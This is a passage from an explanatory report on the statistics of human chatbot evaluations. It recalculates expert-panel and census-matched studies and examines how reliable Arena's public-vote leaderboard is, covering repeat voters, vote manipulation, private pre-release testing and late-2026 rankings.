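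| *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning*, readers | 206 educators and experts | The same 1,333 pairs | 3.2 on average | Yes |
| Petrova and colleagues | 23,404 people in the US and UK | About 24,000 pairs of live conversations | 1 | Yes |
| Badawi and colleagues | 3 clinical experts | 10 replies to each of 1,000 messages | 1 combined expert score | Not reported |
| Kiuchi and colleagues | 15 counseling experts | 18 sessions, 6 for each of 3 chatbot versions | 8 to 10 | Yes |

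The figure of 24,000 for Petrova and colleagues comes from dividing their 119,890 judgments by the five questions that people answered about each pair.

In nearly all of these evaluations, the same person judged both models, so differences in leniency canceled out. The tutoring study *LearnLM* also used the same scenario and the same person playing the student for both conversations in a pair, which removed differences in how people steered the chat.

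With the invented components, the Llama 2 comparison, which had 2,104 raters and 13,372 conversations, could detect a difference of about 0.025 points. This precision applies only to the kinds of prompts in the study, which its designers wrote to fill a list of categories such as grammar and slang. Users may ask for different things in different proportions.

#### When repeat readings make sense

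Both tutoring evaluations used about three readers per pair of conversations, although in the earlier experiments it was better to rate more items once each. That result depends on new items being cheap, but in a tutoring study an expert has to chat with each model before anyone can read the conversations. If a pair of live conversations costs $40 and each reading costs $20, then with the invented components and a large enough panel, the best number of readings per pair is the square root of (40 ÷ 20) × (0.45 ÷ 0.18), or about 2.2. Two or three readings are therefore sensible, and one would be better only if conversations were much cheaper.

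Adding readers can also change what a study measures. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning*, educators who played students in chats with the models ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally for supporting learning goals, but experts who read the same conversations consistently put Gemini first. The experts may have noticed teaching methods that someone playing a student does not, in which case the two groups were judging different things.

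The small sample could also explain the tie in the live stage. If the 1,333 pairs were spread evenly over the ten possible matchups of five models, each matchup had about 133. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two models, the study would have needed one to win about 62% of those, or about 58% if the ranking also used both models' results against the other three. The study could easily have missed a moderate preference for Gemini among the people who chatted.

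#### What the intervals cover

An interval is useful only if it accounts for what would change if the study were repeated. Badawi and colleagues tested whether AI judges score replies as experts do. They averaged each judge's scores over the 1,000 conversations, treated the three experts as a single reference judge, and calculated 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling the nine models. These intervals reflect how much the measured agreement depends on which models were in the study, but not how much it depends on which experts took part.

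The distinction matters because 70,000 expert ratings make the dataset look large. In the example with invented components, three raters can't reliably detect a difference of less than 0.40 between two models, however many replies they rate. Experts may agree with one another more than the example assumes, but whether they do can't be determined from a combined score.

Petrova and colleagues give 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. Their statistical model groups participants by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and allows each group's rating of a chatbot to differ from the chatbot's overall rating. Each participant made roughly one comparison, so no individual's taste can have much influence on the result.

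They also make the broadest claim of the six, because they weight the results to match the US and British populations. All the participants came from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies and employs the paper's authors. Weighting can correct for having too many young people, for example, but not for any differences between young people on Prolific and other young people.

### Recalculating a study with 15 experts

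Kiuchi and colleagues compared three versions of a chatbot counselor: GPT-4-turbo with a one-sentence instruction, GPT-4-turbo with a detailed procedure, and Claude 3 Opus with the same procedure. The procedure required the chatbot to reflect the client's statements back twice before asking each question. Each version held one session with each of six simulated clients, who differed in age and sex. For each client they evaluated, experts rated all three versions' sessions from 1 to 5.

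For overall quality, the experts gave GPT-4-turbo an average of 2.39 with the short instruction and 3.22 with the procedure, a difference of 0.83. The standard error was 0.13, which implies a smallest detectable difference of 0.36. Both figures are probably too low, because the statistical model accounts for stricter experts and better transcripts but not for experts who prefer one version (the mr effect).

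Analyzing the differences within each expert's set of three sessions gives a wider 95% interval, from 0.44 to 1.16. The standard error is about 0.18, which makes the smallest detectable difference about 0.5. The observed difference is well above this, so 15 experts were enough to show that members of their profession would probably prefer the sessions that followed the procedure.

Reusing the same labels could have inflated the difference. The experts didn't know which version was which, but each version was called Moon, Star or Sun throughout, so an expert who disliked Star's first session may have expected less of Star in the next set. Changing the labels between sets would have prevented this.

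The panel was too small to show whether either of the two versions that followed the procedure was better. Claude's average was 0.03 higher than GPT-4-turbo's, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.3. Kiuchi and colleagues rightly say that this does not show the two are equally good.

The result also depends on whether the sessions are treated as fixed or random. Kiuchi and colleagues limit their claim to the 18 sessions they tested. If the claim were extended to new sessions with other clients, six sessions per version could not reliably show a difference smaller than 0.69, even with unlimited experts, given the invented components for prompts and sessions. The observed difference of 0.83 would still exceed that threshold, but not by much. The study's own analysis apparently found very little variation between sessions of the same version, which makes the result more likely to hold, but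 18 sessions give only a rough estimate of that variation.

The reliability of a single expert's overall rating was only 0.25, but averaging 54 ratings per version still showed a clear difference between versions. Reliability was only 0.03 for ratings of how well the counselor handled a client's reluctance to change, because the simulated clients rarely showed reluctance and the experts had little to judge. Adding experts would not have solved this problem, though more realistic clients might have.

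### Recalculating a study with 23,404 participants

Petrova and colleagues let participants choose their own topics. Both models received every message at the same time, so differences in what people wrote could not favor either model. The drawback is that a follow-up question may fit one model's last reply better than the other's. After at least three turns, participants chose the better model or declared a tie.

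The main score is a model's expected points from playing each of the other 27 models once, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. If the 24,000 comparisons were spread evenly, each model took part in about 1,700. The gap between two similar models' win rates then has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the smallest detectable difference is about 4.5 percentage points, or 1.2 points out of 27. The smallest detectable difference is probably larger than this, because weighting the results to match the population makes them less precise.

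Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of the 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. If nearly all the doubt concerns the second-place model, Gemini's lead over that model is about 1.7 standard errors. If that is the true lead, a repeat of the same size would put Gemini ahead of that rival about 96% of the time, but the lead would be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test only about 40% of the time. If the doubt is spread over several rivals, Gemini's lead over each of them must be larger. The evidence that Gemini came first is good, but the gap between the top two models was hard to detect even with 23,404 people. Many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

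Rankings varied more by participants' age than by their ethnicity or politics. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth.

Some of this movement must be chance, because each group provided only 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons. With that many, an analysis of one group could detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more between two models' win rates. But the groups were of similar size, so chance should have moved the rankings about as much for ethnicity and politics as for age. The larger shifts by age therefore probably reflect real differences in taste, and a panel of mostly young adults could have produced a different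 winner.

The number of comparisons needed also depends on what participants are asked. When asked which model was better overall, they declared a tie 10% of the time. For trust, ethics and safety, they did so 65% of the time. If the people who did choose had equally strong preferences on both questions, detecting a difference in trust would take about 2.6 times as many comparisons. Many everyday conversations probably give people no reason to trust one model less than the other. If so, prompts on riskier subjects might help more than extra participants.

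### When a small panel is enough

A panel of 23,404 experts is not feasible. The counseling study took its rating scale from a formal coding system. Coders normally train for about 40 hours to use that system, and even then they agree only moderately on some qualities. Kiuchi and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assemble and train such a team for every new chatbot. Careful expert work is also expensive. Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent about €6,300 in staff time checking how 41 papers described their raters.

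An AI judge is often the cheaper alternative, but it may be worse than a small panel. Kiuchi and colleagues had four AI systems rate the same 18 sessions, and all four gave overall scores that averaged 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than the experts' scores. Three of them also gave GPT-4-turbo higher scores with the short instruction than with the procedure, while the experts clearly preferred the version with the procedure. GPT-5.5, for example, gave the short instruction 4.61 and the procedure 4.14. The AI judges often gave higher scores for a polite tone and quick progress toward a plan, while the experts complained of shallow reflection and too much direction. If an AI judge gives high scores for the wrong qualities in a counseling chatbot, a panel of 15 experts is more useful, even if the experts disagree with one another and the AI judge is consistent.

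Small panels can also find large differences. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer one of two chatbots. Asking 100 people would reveal this preference more than 80% of the time, while asking 25 would reveal it only about 30% of the time. If 80% of people preferred that chatbot, 20 people would be enough. Howcroft and Rieser add that when differences are large, a team may be able to use yes-or-no questions and a simple statistical test instead of a rating scale and a mixed-effects model.

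A study may also need fewer experts when the question has a right answer, such as whether a drug dose is correct, because personal taste affects the ratings less. If the mr component were 0.005 instead of 0.03, the smallest difference that five raters could ever detect would fall from 0.31 to 0.13. A team can check this by having several experts rate the same models and keeping each expert's scores separate.

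A team choosing between two versions for its own use can accept much weaker evidence than it would need for a public claim. In the example with five raters and a true gap of 0.2, the difference is usually not significant, but the better model still gets the higher average 94% of the time, so a team that releases whichever version scores higher will usually choose correctly. With a true gap of 0.05, it would choose correctly only about 65% of the time, but the wrong choice would also matter less to users.

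This reasoning works when the two versions cost about the same and a mistake is easy to reverse. It doesn't justify telling the public that the new version is better, because readers can't see how many other comparisons the team ran and may choose a product based on the claim.

It also doesn't work well for finding rare but serious faults. If a counseling chatbot gives dangerous advice in 5% of its sessions, there is a 74% chance that a sample of six sessions will contain none. Fifteen experts could read those six sessions carefully and all conclude that the chatbot was safe.

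## How public voting on chatbots measures up

A team that hires 15 experts may have too few raters. Public voting sites can attract many more but, unlike the team, don't know who their raters are. The best known site is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project called Chatbot Arena and is now a company. An early paper on the project, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), describes a free website open to everyone. A visitor writes a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Visitors can also declare a tie or say that both replies are bad, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

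### From votes to scores

Arena can't rank models by their win rates, because some may have faced weaker opponents. It uses the Bradley–Terry statistical model instead, which gives each chatbot one score and predicts any matchup from the gap between two scores:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A chatbot that scores 400 points above another should win ten votes for every one it loses, or 91% of them. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead to about 51%. Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

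Suppose chatbot A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a gap of about 70 points, so if C's score is 1,000, B's is 1,070 and A's is 1,141. A should then beat C 69% of the time, even though voters have never compared the two.

Now suppose A and C do meet, and A wins only 55 votes out of 100. No three scores fit all the results. The best compromise is 1,000 for C, 1,035 for B and 1,070 for A, which implies that A beats C more easily than it beats B, but in the votes A beat B more easily. If this mismatch isn't due to chance, A may be good at the things B is bad at, and a single score per model can't represent that.

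### What more votes can and can't fix

In each vote, one person judges both models on the same prompt, so the voter's leniency and the prompt's difficulty cancel out, as in any crossed design. The site averages the remaining errors, such as those from differing tastes, over a huge number of people and prompts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,795,852 votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024. Counting each network address as one voter, the votes came from 491,867 people, who cast fewer than four votes each on average. Prompts are nested in voters because each voter writes their own. In the earlier calculations, this was also the most precise way to use a fixed number of ratings.

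However, this precision applies only to the people who visit the site and the prompts they type there. Suppose programmers make up half of the voters but only a tenth of all chatbot users, and that 60% of programmers and 45% of other people prefer model A. Model A will win 52.5% of the votes, although only 46.5% of users prefer it. After 200 votes, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 59%, which includes the true figure of 46.5%. After a million votes, it runs from 52.4% to 52.6%, and the site will almost certainly name the wrong winner.

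Arena weights its votes to balance models, not voters. Since July 2025, it has given less weight to matchups that appear often, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This helps new models with few votes, but it doesn't make the voters resemble any other population.

Voters' standards can also change over time. Chen and colleagues looked at 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The share rose about as fast among individual voters whom the site recorded for at least a month, so new voters can't fully explain the rise. Judging by the difficulty labels in the data, harder prompts explained little of it. The data don't include the prompts, so subtler changes in what people asked may have played a part.

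Among votes that picked a winner, though, the stronger model's share showed no trend during 2024, when most of the voting took place. The site is therefore better at showing which of two models people prefer than at showing whether either is good enough.

### Repeat voters and repeated prompts

Voters cast an average of four votes each, but in the data on unchanged models, the most active 1% cast 22% of the votes. A confidence interval that treats all votes as independent can therefore be too narrow.

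Suppose two models receive 1,000 votes, half from people who vote once and half from ten people who vote 50 times each. If the votes were independent, the margin of error would be about 3.1 percentage points. But someone who likes one model's style will tend to vote for it again. If any two votes by the same person correlate at just 0.05, the 1,000 votes give about as much precision as 450 independent ones, and the margin of error is 4.6 points.

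Popular prompts cause the same problem. If thousands of visitors paste in the same riddle, a model that happens to answer it correctly will win most of those votes. Arena therefore limits how many votes it keeps on the most common 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes.

Resampling whole people, rather than individual votes, accounts for repeat voters. The analyst randomly draws as many voters as the original data contains, allowing repeats, and includes all the votes of each person drawn. The analyst then recalculates the scores, repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Someone with 50 votes will be missing from some draws and appear twice in others, so the interval reflects how much the scores depend on that person. Drawing individual votes would hide this, because nearly every draw would contain about 50 of that person's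 votes.

Arena does not appear to do this. Until July 2025, it calculated its intervals by resampling the data, and it has since used a formula that gives nearly the same results. When the company, then called LMArena, published its ranking software, the sample code calculated 95% intervals using only the names of the two models and the winner, so it couldn't distinguish 50 votes by one person from 50 votes by 50 people.

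It is hard to say how much wider the intervals should be. Frequent voters see many different pairs of models, so their tastes probably affect any one comparison less than in the example. Events that affect everyone in the same week may matter more. When Chen and colleagues allowed for these events, the standard error of the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes increased from 0.07 to 0.18 points. Votes that compare two models may be less sensitive to such events.

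### Careless and dishonest votes

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) tested how much careless voting could change a ranking. They took about 55,000 published Arena votes on 64 models, replaced some with random votes and ranked the models again. When they replaced 10%, one of the three models they followed fell from 36th to 41st, another rose from 39th to 34th, and the third stayed at 21st.

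Random votes don't favor any particular model, so these shifts probably mean that the rankings were already uncertain. The three models together took part in less than 10% of the votes, an average of at most about 1,800 each. Even if every vote were sincere, a score based on 1,800 votes would have a margin of error of about 16 points. The 10% rate of careless voting is also only an assumption, because nobody knows the true rate on Arena.

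Dishonest votes do more damage because they all push in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that recognizes a model's replies by how likely that model would be to choose each word. It identified at least 91% of that model's replies and wrongly flagged 10% to 13% of other models' replies. A developer could use such a program to find its own model and vote for it. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues got automated votes past the site's bot checks, casting only ties to avoid distorting the results.

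In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. This may catch someone who always clicks the same button, but careless voters are hard to distinguish from those with unusual tastes. Zhao and colleagues found that four committed students hardly agreed when judging answers to open-ended questions, even with clear instructions and unlimited time.

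### How two votes can change the leader

Even without bad votes, a handful of votes can decide which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that deleting two of 57,477 Arena votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between the leaders, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the scores.

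In both of the deleted votes, the same GPT-4 version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets strongly affect Bradley–Terry scores. If a leading model is expected to win 95% of its votes against a weak opponent, one loss lowers its score about 19 times as much as one win raises it.

Huang and colleagues searched for the votes that mattered most, whereas deleting two votes at random would almost never change the leader. If two votes can swap the top two models, those models were practically tied, and a reader who checked the intervals would not have relied on their order. Similarly, deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games would swap the top two professional basketball teams. But Huang and colleagues also found rankings in which the intervals indicated a single leader, and deleting a small share of the votes still changed that.

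MT-Bench, where experts judged replies to 80 carefully written questions, was much more stable. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes to swap the top two models. They suggest that the experts and the better questions explain this. However, MT-Bench had only six models, and the top two may have been further apart.

### Private tests before release

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that Arena gave some developers an unfair advantage. A few companies privately tested many versions of a model, 27 in one case, and could then publish only the best result.

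Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If 27 identical versions each received 3,000 votes, their scores would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average.

In its reply, Arena gave a similar estimate of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It said that this advantage disappears as new votes come in, and that any developer may test several versions, though large companies have more models to test. Arena also disputed some of the paper's figures, including the claim that training on Arena data could improve a model's performance by 112%. That figure came from a test scored by an AI judge, so it doesn't measure how much human voters would prefer the trained model.

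Arena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck, but they don't help if voters saw a different version from the one the public gets. In April 2025, Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick turned out to be a version customized to appeal to human raters. Arena changed its rules and said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Willison also criticized Arena's first response to the paper for avoiding a central point, that companies could test dozens of versions and keep the weaker results secret.

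Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after its release. In its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena also promises a public list of retired models. Arena still lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model and shares those results only with them.

Arena now also has a commercial interest in its relations with developers. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Arena's annualized revenue reached $100 million within eight months of its first paid product, and thinks the early customers were mostly AI laboratories and large companies.

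### Recruiting a balanced panel instead

Petrova and colleagues asked people to make the same kind of choice between two anonymous models, but they recruited the voters themselves.

| | Arena data, May 2023 to August 2024 | Petrova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 491,867 network addresses | 23,404 people |
| Comparisons | 1,795,852 | About 24,000 |
| Models | 129 | 28 |
| Who votes | Anyone who visits the site | People recruited by country, age, ethnicity and politics |
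| Pay | None | £9 an hour |
| Shortest conversation | One turn | Three turns |

Researchers who know who voted can correct for an unbalanced sample. In the example with programmers, researchers using a panel could give the programmers' votes a tenth of the total weight and get the correct 46.5%. Petrova and colleagues weight their Bradley–Terry scores by age, ethnicity and politics in the same way. The shifts in their rankings by age show that the mix of raters can change the outcome, and some of the DICES results suggest the same. Weighting can't correct for traits that Petrova and colleagues left out, such as education or experience with chatbots.

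The main drawback is cost. A typical session took 15 minutes, so participants earned about £2.25 per comparison, or roughly £54,000 in total. Collecting as many comparisons as the Arena data contains would cost about £4 million. A panel of affordable size will therefore miss small differences that Arena could detect among its own visitors.

Paid participants may also ask different questions from people who visit a chatbot site for their own reasons. In Petrova and colleagues' study, about 72% of the conversations were requests for information, and only 2.4% were requests for technical help. If a developer mainly wants to know which model programmers prefer, Arena's self-selected voters may resemble its customers more than a census-matched panel does.

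### Arena in late 2026

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's general ranking in the week of November 16 to 22, 2026, with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520 and Gemini 4 Neon with 1,513, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503, and two points separated seventh place from tenth. Kimi K3 was 22nd with 1,488. A week earlier, Carbon had led Argon by four points, according to IT之家.

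These gaps are small. By the formula, Carbon should win about 51% of its votes against Argon and 56% against Kimi K3. Reliably detecting Carbon's seven-point lead over Argon would take about 19,000 independent votes between the two models, or about 39,000 for each model if they mostly faced other opponents of similar strength. Arena may list a new model after as few as 1,000 votes, when its margin of error is about 22 points, nearly the gap between third and 22nd place.

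Arena now publishes a "rank spread" next to each model's rank, showing the best and worst places that the intervals allow. According to Arena, a model's best possible place depends only on how many others have intervals entirely above its own. If every score had a margin of error of five points, Carbon and Argon would count as tied because their intervals would overlap. Two models would need to be more than ten points apart to avoid a tie, although a gap of just over seven points would be significant in an ordinary test. This stricter rule may partly make up for intervals that are too narrow because of repeat voters.

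Since May 2026, the rankings have also included votes from ordinary chats with one model that the site turns into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. These chats involve more coding and longer, harder questions. Arena found that voters in these chats favored the reply on the left, and that a model had an advantage if one from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat. It corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry calculation, much as it already did for reply style.

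These terms don't correct for the change in what people ask, so a model that is good at coding could rise in the ranking without improving. The voters may be changing too, since Sacra reports that monthly visitors rose from 5 million to 10 million between January and June 2026.
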